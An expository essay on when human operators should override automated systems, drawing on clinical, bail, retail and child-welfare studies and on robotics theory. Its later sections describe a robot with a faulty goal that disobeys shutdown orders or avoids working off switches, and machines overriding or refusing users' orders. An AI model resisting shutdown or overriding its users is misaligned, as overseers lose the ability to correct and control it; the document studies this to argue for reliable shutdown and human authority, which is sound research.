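Designers shouldn't treat the 70% threshold as fixed, because an aid's value also depends on the operator's own accuracy. An expert who is right 95% of the time has little to gain from an aid that is right 80% of the time, unless the two make different mistakes. The percentage can also mislead when failures are rare. If one check in a hundred involves a failure, an alarm that never sounds is 99% reliable but detects no failures. The threshold marks the point at which an aid stops helping the person. Deciding when a person should override a good system requires the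 break-even rule, which marks the point at which overrides stop improving the system's results.

### Overrides in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues collected seven studies in which clinicians diagnosed a case, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. If the AI's answer is treated as the default and any different final answer as an override, their published counts are enough to calculate every quantity in the rule except the costs.

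| Study | AI errors (*e*) | Errors corrected (*h*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | Override precision | Accuracy, AI alone | Accuracy, final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 20% | 66% | 20% | 45% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 41% | 70% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 17% | 49% | 16% | 37% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 19% | 39% | 10% | 48% | 81% | 80% |
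| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | 69% | 78% | 88% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 27% | 42% | 5% | 74% | 73% | 80% |

The final decision beats the AI exactly where precision is above 50%. This follows from arithmetic, so it is not evidence for the rule. The radiologists who read knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but still made the results worse, because they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. The endoscopists who examined colorectal lesions corrected only 42% of the errors but rejected very few correct answers. Judging the two groups only by the errors they caught would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

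In the four studies where overrides lowered accuracy, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians' unaided first diagnoses. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly or clearly more accurate than the AI. But five of the seven AIs were simulated, so their errors may not resemble those of a real product.

Shi and colleagues' data contain a similar trade-off. In one condition, Google's Gemini divided each question into smaller ones, answered most of them and left people to review or complete the work. With this help, the raters' panels corrected 22% of the errors Gemini made on its own, compared with 36% without help. But they also got about 11% of the questions Gemini had answered correctly wrong, down from 22%, and finished roughly one percentage point ahead of Gemini. The researchers caution that such comparisons do not establish what caused the difference. Even so, the loss of useful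 corrections would matter to anyone concerned mainly with the system's worst errors.

### What the meta-analyses found

The largest body of evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

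On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision and so had full authority over the AI's suggestions.

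In one set of experiments in the meta-analysis, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified pictures of birds, each time with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so for every hundred reviews they changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they corrected 17 more answers per hundred than they made wrong. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the entire difference came from how well people chose when to disagree with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves.

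This result is consistent with the break-even rule but tests it only roughly, because the meta-analysis does not report how many errors people corrected and how many correct answers they wrongly changed. It is also evidence against the idea that a pair always performs somewhere between its two members, since the combination could then never beat both. Two popular remedies, showing the AI's confidence and explaining its answers, made no significant difference on average.

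Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find papers, extract their results and update the analysis as new work appears. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but other features of those experiments may explain this correlation.

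Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether people's authority over the AI raises or lowers performance. Anyone setting that authority should compare the performance of people using the AI with that of the AI alone.

### Doctors with and without AI

In a trial published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some with only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

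That model, GPT-4, is now old. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials, by Goh and colleagues in 2025 and Everett and colleagues in 2026, in which AI did improve doctors' work. The doctor and the AI together did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten studies and also found that adding a doctor did not always improve on the AI. Their estimates are very imprecise, since some rest on only two studies.

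The most informative of these trials is in Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), *First, do NOHARM*. In it, 101 American generalist physicians wrote patient plans for cases drawn from real requests for specialist advice. Physicians who could consult GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources but still scored below many AI systems working alone. These physicians often left out appropriate steps that the model had suggested. If they had kept those steps, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the model actually did.

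The physicians wrote their own plans and had no default to override, so the trial does not directly measure *h* and *f*, but it suggests that much of the loss came from discarding good advice. In the wider benchmark, more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were also omissions. A doctor who kept the model's sound suggestions and added what it had missed could correct the most common kind of severe error while making very little else worse.

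## Measuring what existing overrides do to performance

The clinical studies could count good and bad overrides because researchers knew the correct diagnosis in every case. An organisation's own records are less helpful because they usually show only what happened after an override, not what would have happened without it.

Suppose a clerk rewrites the 100 worst-looking of a program's 1,000 draft replies. Of the customers who receive a rewritten reply, 20% complain, compared with 5% of the rest. This fourfold difference doesn't measure the effect of rewriting, because the drafts the clerk chose might have drawn more complaints anyway. The records would be the same whether 40% of those drafts would have drawn a complaint unchanged, in which case the clerk halved the complaints, or only 10% would have, in which case the clerk doubled them.

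In sales forecasting, it is easy to measure whether an override helped, because both the original forecast and the changed one can be compared with actual sales. If a planner changes a forecast from 100 units to 80 and the shop sells 70, the change helped, unless the shop ran out of stock. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets made this comparison for about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while large downward ones usually improved it.

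Bail decisions are much harder to check. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go free until the trial. If a released defendant misses a court date or is arrested again, the court finds out, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, call this the selective label problem. The simplest fix is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same risk score. That assumption fails if judges jail people because of facts the score leaves out, and the purpose of an audit is to find out whether judges use those facts well.

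### Bail judges and an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to estimate the missing outcomes. It studies 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm uses facts such as age and criminal history to score each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again. It recommends jail for defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. Judges see the scores, the recommendation, and details the algorithm does not use, such as whether the defendant is homeless or may threaten a witness.

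The judges jailed 12% of the defendants the algorithm would have released, and released 54% of those it would have jailed. Defendants released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those released in line with it. The algorithm had already rated the first group as riskier, so the gap shows that its scores help predict these outcomes, but not whether the judges chose well among the risky defendants.

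A judge may also override the algorithm simply because he or she is stricter or more lenient than its designers. To separate this preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. For each judge, they calculated

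Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm at the same release rate),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. If Δ*M* is positive, the judge's overrides make the decisions less accurate.

Court records contain the first *M* but not the second, because the algorithm would release some people the judge jailed. The researchers filled this gap using the way the court assigns cases. Judges work in rotating shifts, so the judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is on duty. This assignment is quasi-random, meaning that it isn't done by lottery, but defendants arrested at the same time and place should still be similar on average whichever judge they get.

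The researchers then consider all defendants with a risk score at or below some cutoff. If one judge released every one of them, that judge's records would show how the whole group behaves, including people like those other judges jail. Where no judge is that lenient, the researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a straight line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct is 15% for judges who release 70% of the group and 14% for those who release 90%, the line reaches 13.5% at full release. Repeating this for a series of cutoffs shows how the algorithm would perform at different release rates. Over all cases, the judges' release rates ranged from about 70% to more than 95%, so the line did not extend far beyond the data.

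On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5 points, so the true increase could plausibly be between 1.4 and 3.4 points. If the city had set a performance floor two or three points below the algorithm alone, the study could not have shown whether the judges were above it. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. That estimate is much less certain than the others, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%.

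The abstract of the journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), repeats that 90% of judges underperformed the algorithm, 10% outperformed it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4 points and the 69% come from the working paper.

### What the better judges did differently

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them. They also used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges were harsher on defendants with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. The weaker judges were also more likely to release people with aggravating factors noted in their files, although those factors did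 predict misconduct.

Weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After they heard a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

These differences reflected more than luck. When the first half of a judge's cases predicted performance one point below the algorithm's, the judge's performance in the second half averaged about 0.7 points below it. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to grade each one reliably. The researchers' "high-skill" group generously included any judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. A court could use such results to review its general policy on overrides, but they would be a weak basis for taking authority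 away from a particular judge.

### Whether the judges had other aims

The comparison treats every judge as trying to prevent misconduct at a given release rate. In this city, the law gives judges that aim and forbids others, such as punishing a defendant who won't admit guilt. In sentencing, however, a judge may properly consider punishment and deterrence as well as the risk of a new crime. A sentence that looks like a poor prediction of that risk may then be a reasonable decision about punishment or deterrence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem.

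Judges may have other aims even where the law forbids them, and Angelova and colleagues tested whether such aims could explain the apparently weak judges' results. To allow for judges who cared most about serious crimes and little about missed court dates, the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated harm to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but the more accurate judges also tended to be the fairer ones, which suggests that the weaker judges were not generally accepting more misconduct in return for smaller disparities. The researchers also divided defendants by race, age, education and the severity of the charge, and at least 74% of judges underperformed in every group.

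These tests make it unlikely that other aims explain the whole result, though judges clearly respond to more than risk. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of judicial elections, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Albright (2025) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges who follow official advice get less blame if things go wrong.

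If judges jail people partly to avoid blame, their overrides still lower performance as the law defines it, but the remedy would be different. Training a judge to predict better will do little if the judge already knows that a defendant is probably safe but is worried about press coverage.

### Ignoring some overrides at random

A company can often avoid extrapolation by running an experiment. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, worked with a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's tool flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores, but its buyers overrode more than half of the suggestions. In the experiment, the company carried out the overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according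 to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

In this design, buyers still choose which products to override the system on, but the company can compare stores that follow the overrides with stores that ignore them. Because the stores that ignored the overrides were chosen at random, a difference in profit is unlikely to come from differences between the stores themselves.

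The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it by more than 23% for products new to the market. New products have little sales history for the tool to learn from, while buyers can ask their contacts at the manufacturers what is selling. Most of the products were mature or declining, so the losses on those outweighed the gains on new ones. A retailer that looked only at the overall figure might have taken away the buyers' authority over new products too.

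In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, overrides raised profitability by 4.92% on average. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared products whose demand forecasts merchants could adjust with products left to the automation. The merchants changed an input to the inventory algorithm, which then calculated the stock. The two experiments do not show whether people should correct a system's inputs rather than its outputs, because neither compared the two kinds of authority directly. Trials of different authority levels could make that comparison.

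In the web appendix, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele show that 97% of the net gain came from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before. Adjustments lowered profits on some of the products that earned little. Yet merchants changed about four in five forecasts for established products, whether the product earned much or little, so much of their effort probably achieved nothing.

The appendix also gives a version of the break-even rule for numerical adjustments, which are rarely simply right or wrong. Let *x* be the error in the system's forecast and *a* the merchant's adjustment. Leaving aside any consistent bias, the adjustment changes the variance of the error by

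var(*a*) + 2 cov(*x*, *a*).

The first term is the extra variation the merchant introduces, which always makes the forecast worse. The second is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. In the experiment, the first term was about 2,361 and the second about −4,130, so the merchants reduced the variance by about 1,769. If their adjustments had been less closely related to the errors, the merchants could have made the forecasts worse even though they knew something useful.

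More accurate forecasts do not always bring more profit. The adjustments raised profits more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, even though the accuracy gains were no larger. An audit should therefore measure the outcome the organisation wants to protect, even if accuracy is easier to calculate.

Results from one kind of work may not carry over to another. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency case lists drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. Replacing the managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by five percentage points. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used field experiments to study managers' power to override prices at the online retailer Zalando.

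### Comparing the person, the machine and the two together

A shop can ignore a buyer's override to learn from it, but a court cannot lawfully ignore a judge, and a power station should not ignore the person trying to stop a pump. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) instead randomise only whether the person sees the machine's recommendation. The person always makes the final decision.

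Their trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant on a promise to return to court or to require cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, with an overall recommendation. The researchers counted two kinds of error: releasing someone without bail who was then arrested for a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime if released without it.

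Nobody can observe the second kind of error directly, but researchers can use random assignment to measure how its frequency differs between the two groups. Suppose that without the PSA, the judge releases 500 people per thousand who then stay out of trouble, and that with it, the judge releases 520. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Whatever that number is, the judge with the PSA must have required needless bail from about 20 fewer of them per thousand.

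Comparing the judge with the PSA alone is harder, because a judge decided every case. When the judge required bail from someone the PSA would have released, the result of releasing them is unknown. The researchers therefore calculate the best and worst results consistent with the data. The range between them is wider when the judge and the PSA disagree more often.

In the 1,891 cases analysed, the judge went against the PSA's recommendation just over 30% of the time. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it more often, by about 5.6 percentage points, but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The PSA alone would have required needless bail substantially more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly better than the PSA if one needless bail decision counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one new arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show which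 was better, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio tested.

Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method because they come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. They also tried Llama 3, a language model that is now old, and found that it was also harsher than the judge.

The algorithm outperformed most judges in one city's bail study, but the judge outperformed the algorithm in the Dane County study. The studies covered different algorithms and courts, and they also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to each judge's release rate, which tests how well it ranks defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations unchanged, including its harsher threshold for requiring bail. A tool that ranks people well can still make many needless bail decisions if its threshold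 is badly set. Anyone using these methods to set an operator's authority should probably make both comparisons, because moving a threshold may be easier than restricting the operator.

### What an override log should contain

All these methods depend on records that many organisations don't keep. The log must cover the cases operators left alone as well as those they overrode, since otherwise there is nothing to compare the overrides with.

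| What to record | Why the audit needs it |
|---|---|
| The system's proposed action, its score and the software version | An updated system may propose something else if someone reruns the case later |
| The operator's action and whether it took effect | The audit must separate bad judgement from orders the equipment did not carry out |
| The operator's reason | It can reveal private information or a different aim |
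| The time of the proposal, the override and the outcome | It shows what the operator could have known, and whether there was time to act |
| The outcome, defined in the same way for every case | Otherwise overridden cases may look worse only because someone checked them more closely |

Operators should record their reasons for an override before they know the outcome, because it is easy to invent a good reason afterwards. *Against your better judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, recommends that managers justify their adjustments in writing and that organisations assess the results. A short list of reasons with room for a comment would make the entries easier to compare.

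Recording the reasons for overrides matters most when operators act on someone else's wishes. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a model's advice on which products to stock. For company-owned stores, 7% of their overrides were downward, compared with 37% for independent stores, whose owners preferred to stock less. Those downward overrides often kept out products that would probably have sold. Without a recorded reason, an auditor might train the managers in forecasting when the disagreement was with the store owners.

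The log should also record what the operator saw. Albright's results suggest that people may decide differently when they see only a risk score than when they see an explicit recommendation to release. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues could reconstruct most of what each judge knew because judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. When an operator acts on a telephone call or a strange noise, there is no record of it unless someone writes it down.

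Finally, the organisation should record how each case reached its operator. If a supervisor sends the most difficult customers to the best clerk, that clerk's results may look worse than everyone else's. Assigning ordinary cases at random among qualified clerks would make their overrides much easier to compare and would usually cost very little.

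## Allowing for a system that pursues the wrong goal

Auditors need a measure of performance to judge an override. If that measure omits something that matters, they will count correct overrides as harmful, even if they keep better records.

Suppose a delivery firm's route planner minimises fuel plus driving time, valued at 50p a minute. It picks a route that takes 20 minutes and £4 of fuel, or £14 in all. The driver overrides it and takes one that needs 25 minutes and £5 of fuel, or £17.50. By the firm's measure, the override loses £3.50. But the planner's route passes a primary school as the children come out, and the risk of an accident there has an expected cost of £6. Once that risk is included, the planner's route costs £20 and the override saves £2.50. After 100 such overrides, the firm's records show a loss of £350, although the drivers have saved £250.

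The planner usually leaves out the same things as the records, because the firm built it to do well on that measure. A rule that blocks any override the planner scores too far below its own choice would therefore block overrides that correct the planner's goal. A better measure helps, but nobody can be sure it is complete.

### Child protection workers and a risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the score would have produced alone. By the tool's own targets, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the score was right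 for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%.

The researchers could not tell whether the workers or the tool was more accurate. They also doubted that the comparison was fair. Judging the workers by the tool's targets was like scoring players at "a game they are not actually playing", because the workers had a different idea of a good decision.

One difference between the score and the workers' decisions remained after the correction. The score alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. When the workers decided, the gap was 7.1 points. An audit that measured only accuracy would not count the smaller gap in the workers' favor, even if the county cared about it.

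*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) used an outcome from outside the child protection system, hospital admissions for injuries. In its trial of 4,681 children in another American county, teams of workers could consult a similar score for a randomly chosen set of families. The score predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. Teams with the score did not investigate high-scoring children any more often, so someone measuring agreement with the score might have concluded that they were ignoring it. Yet injury admissions were 21% lower among the children whose cases they handled.

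Grimon and Mills suggest that the workers were looking for children whom an investigation would help, who are not always the children at highest risk. Of those with the top score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, and another investigation might have added little. The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children. Even on assumptions that favoured the score, children did slightly better when workers used it at their own discretion, though chance could explain the difference.

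### Obedience and autonomy advantage

Roboticists have studied the same problem from the other side, by working out when a machine should carry out an order that looks wrong. In the model of Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot either performs it or does something else. The robot's aim is to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what is rewarding. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as a route's driving time and fuel. The robot observes the features and estimates the weights from the person's orders, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The model has two central quantities:

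obedience = the probability that the robot follows the order

autonomy advantage = the expected value of (reward from the robot's action − reward from the order).

A robot that always obeys gives the person full authority, but its autonomy advantage is zero because it always does what the person orders. A positive advantage therefore requires some disobedience, although disobedience can also make the advantage negative.

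With a correct model, the best possible robot never has a negative advantage, because it can always obey and disobeys only when it expects something better. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot always obeys if and only if the person is perfectly rational, meaning they always order the best action. In that case, the latest order is best under every set of weights consistent with the orders so far, so the robot can't improve on it. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a long run of orders still reveals roughly what they want, so the robot can recognise an order that doesn't serve that goal. A driver who has chosen the fastest route 95 times and then orders a slower one with no other benefit has probably made a mistake.

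The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The person and the robot must have the same goal. Each round must be independent, so that an action now does not change the choices available later. The robot must have a correct model of which features matter, and the best possible robot must also have a correct model of how prone the person is to error.

In the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions. Each action had ten randomly drawn features, and the feature weights were also random. The simulated person ordered each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/2), so better actions were ordered more often. When the model was correct, the robot's advantage rose towards its maximum as it learned, and its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders. Less rational people eventually gained more from the robot's autonomy, but it learned more slowly from their orders.

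### Missing and irrelevant features

Milli and colleagues also tested robots that had the wrong features. A robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed too little, and could leave the person worse off than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than one with the correct model, but it still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum.

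If the delivery example had a third route that took 30 minutes and £6 of fuel, the driver's route would be exactly halfway between the other two in both time and fuel, so no weighting of time and fuel could make it the single best. A robot whose model includes only those two features will treat an order to take the driver's route as a mistake, however often the driver repeats it. If the model also includes whether a route passes a school, some weighting makes the order sensible. An irrelevant feature, such as the number of roundabouts, can also make a mistaken order look sensible, but with enough orders the robot learns to give that feature almost no weight.

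Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few. Milli and colleagues also recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until models are better.

### Detecting that something is missing

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. It uses a robot that always adopts the weights under which the person's past orders are most probable. After a single order, the robot adopts weights that make that order the best action, if any such weights exist. It should therefore obey nearly every first order if it has the right features.

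During a trial period of ten orders, the robot obeys every one. For each order, it also calculates what it would have done if it had never received any others. If it would have disobeyed more than a small share of them, its model is probably missing something, so the robot obeys all orders from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when the model was missing features, and equally well when it had them all.

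An organisation could adapt the test to its override log by checking, for each override, whether any reasonable weighting of the recorded outcomes would justify it. Careless mistakes should be scattered, so if several drivers keep avoiding the same street at the same hour for no recorded benefit, the measure is more likely to be wrong than the drivers are.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a more gradual test for a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. Suppose someone pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's model doesn't include distance from the table. An ordinary learning robot would pick whichever of its existing goals fitted the push best and change its behaviour in a way the person didn't intend. The new method also estimates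 how well any of the goals explains the push. If none does, the robot learns little from it, which avoids the unintended change, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep the cup close to the table. An earlier version, described in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), reduced unintended learning in a user study.

The two approaches are in tension. Extra features make a robot more obedient, but Bobu and colleagues point out that a richer model can also explain almost any single correction fairly well, which makes a missing feature harder to detect. The robot may then need many varied corrections before the fault shows.

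### A stop that does not depend on the goal

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a fault that the first-order test would miss. A robot with this fault registers two different actions as one and always performs the worse of them. The person keeps ordering the better action, and the robot predicts every order correctly, so it passes the test. If the better action is shutting down, the robot can pass and still disobey every order to shut down.

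Carey also gives a numerical example in which a robot has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. In half of the games where the error is present, the robot treats a loss of 50 as a gain of 54, so it takes the harmful action whatever the person orders. This happens in 5% of all games and lowers the average result by 2.5. No game can yield more than 2, so the average is negative however well the person plays. Adding a shutdown order changes nothing if the robot uses its faulty goal to decide whether to obey. If the robot must obey the order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9.

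Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified module that carries out shutdown orders even when the rest of the system is faulty. This is sound advice for any automated system that can do serious damage, but it is not a complete solution, because in other versions of the game the robot gains by avoiding situations where the shutdown button works.

More recent work has looked for goals that remove this incentive. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, across a broad class of problems, no single reward function can meet all five standard conditions for a system that accepts correction. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety above the task. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, a machine will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about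 what the person wants, though this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

### When a machine should refuse an order

A guide dog rightly refuses to lead its owner into traffic. Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that machines working with people should also be able to refuse bad orders. The machine would identify the plan behind an order and check that plan against standing goals such as the person's safety. If the plan conflicted with those goals, the machine could ask for clarification, suggest an alternative or, if necessary, override the order.

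Mirsky assumes, at least for now, that the person and the machine share all their goals, but that is in doubt here. One of the paper's examples is a grammar checker that corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. But a lawyer may have chosen the odd wording deliberately, in which case the software would be undoing a correct override.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by dividing knowledge between the person and the machine. The person knows which actions reach the goal, while the machine knows which are harmful. The machine can only block or allow what the person proposes. If a safe path exists, the best strategies lead to the goal, even though the machine doesn't know what the goal is worth. If the machine is mistaken about the person's aims, it can do less damage here, but it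 must still identify every hazard correctly.

The model also contains what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps, situations from which the person can never reach the goal but the machine can keep preventing harm. The scoring rule is itself a small example of a wrong goal, because the machine earns a point for every harmful order it blocks and so does best where the person keeps giving harmful orders forever.

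In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) want machines to give reasons for every refusal, and they list the kinds of refusal that a user should be able to override.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override the refusal? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to other people or the surroundings | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
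| Damage to the machine | In an emergency |
| The machine has a more efficient use of its time | In an emergency |

The user must have the authority to override the refusal and must accept liability for the result. This works well for a passenger who needs a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital, but badly for phishing emails, one of the paper's examples of an immoral order, because a fraudster's acceptance of liability does little to help the victims.

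The ban on overriding a refusal that protects others is also risky if the machine can be wrong about the danger. MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading, and a pilot who could not override it could not have saved the passengers. A refusal that operators cannot override is safest when the machine can reliably identify the danger and doing nothing is harmless.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) trained simulated robots to handle risky orders. Removing "comply" from the robot's options when the risk was high eliminated unsafe compliance, while a method that penalised violations during training made robots overcautious. People rated refusals as most trustworthy when the robot offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly for a crate too heavy to lift.

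### Where to widen the operator's authority

The break-even rule can take account of a doubtful goal. Let *q* be the share of overrides in which the operator has noticed something real that the measure omits. Each of those brings a net gain *G*, and each of the others a loss *L*. Allowing the overrides improves the result when

*q* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

In the delivery example, *L* is £3.50 and *G* is £2.50, so the drivers need a good reason for more than 58% of their detours. If the expected cost of passing the school were £35 instead of £6, *G* would be £31.50 and 10% would be enough.

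Operators should therefore have the most authority where the objective is least certain, since *q* is likely to be higher there, and where the omitted harm could be large. One warning sign is that the system predicts a substitute for what the organisation cares about, as the foster-care score did. Others are open disagreement about the aim, conditions that have changed since the designers set it, and repeated overrides that nobody can explain from the recorded outcomes. Where the goal is simple and agreed, as in converting currencies, *q* is close to zero and little is lost by giving operators narrow authority.

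Operators must also be able to notice what the system has missed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) provides some evidence that they can. The Allegheny tool displayed wrongly calculated scores for a time, and workers were more likely to override a score that was badly wrong. Their decisions matched the correct scores better than the displayed ones. However, a faulty goal may be harder to notice than a calculation error, and the weaker bail judges described earlier used their plentiful extra information badly.

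An operator can also defend almost any bad override by citing an aim that nobody measures. The organisation should therefore check a sample of the reasons in its override log against evidence from outside the system's own measure, such as the hospital records that Grimon and Mills used. If the danger near the school is real, the firm should add it to the planner, and drivers will then need less authority over that street.

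## Choosing how the operator's authority is limited

The delivery firm could limit its drivers' detours in several ways. The planner could reject any detour longer than ten minutes, or accept one only after the driver confirms it. The firm could also require a dispatcher to approve detours first, or let drivers choose them only near schools. These limits leave drivers with different amounts of authority and fail in different ways.

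| Form of limit | How it works | What it protects | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted override | Every order takes effect at once | The operator's freedom to act on private information | A mistaken order takes effect just as fast |
| Right to stop only | The operator can halt the system but not substitute another action | People near a runaway machine, including from a bad substitute | Stopping may itself be dangerous |
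| Soft limit | The order needs extra force or a confirmation | Against slips, while leaving a way through | Pushing through becomes a habit |
| Hard limit | No order can go past a set point | Against every order beyond that point | It blocks the rare order that was right |
| Delay or second approval | The order waits for a time or for another person | Against haste and one person's error | The harm comes first, or the second person agrees without looking |
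| Conditional authority | The operator has authority only in certain measured conditions | Against actions that are safe only sometimes | A faulty sensor gives or removes authority wrongly |

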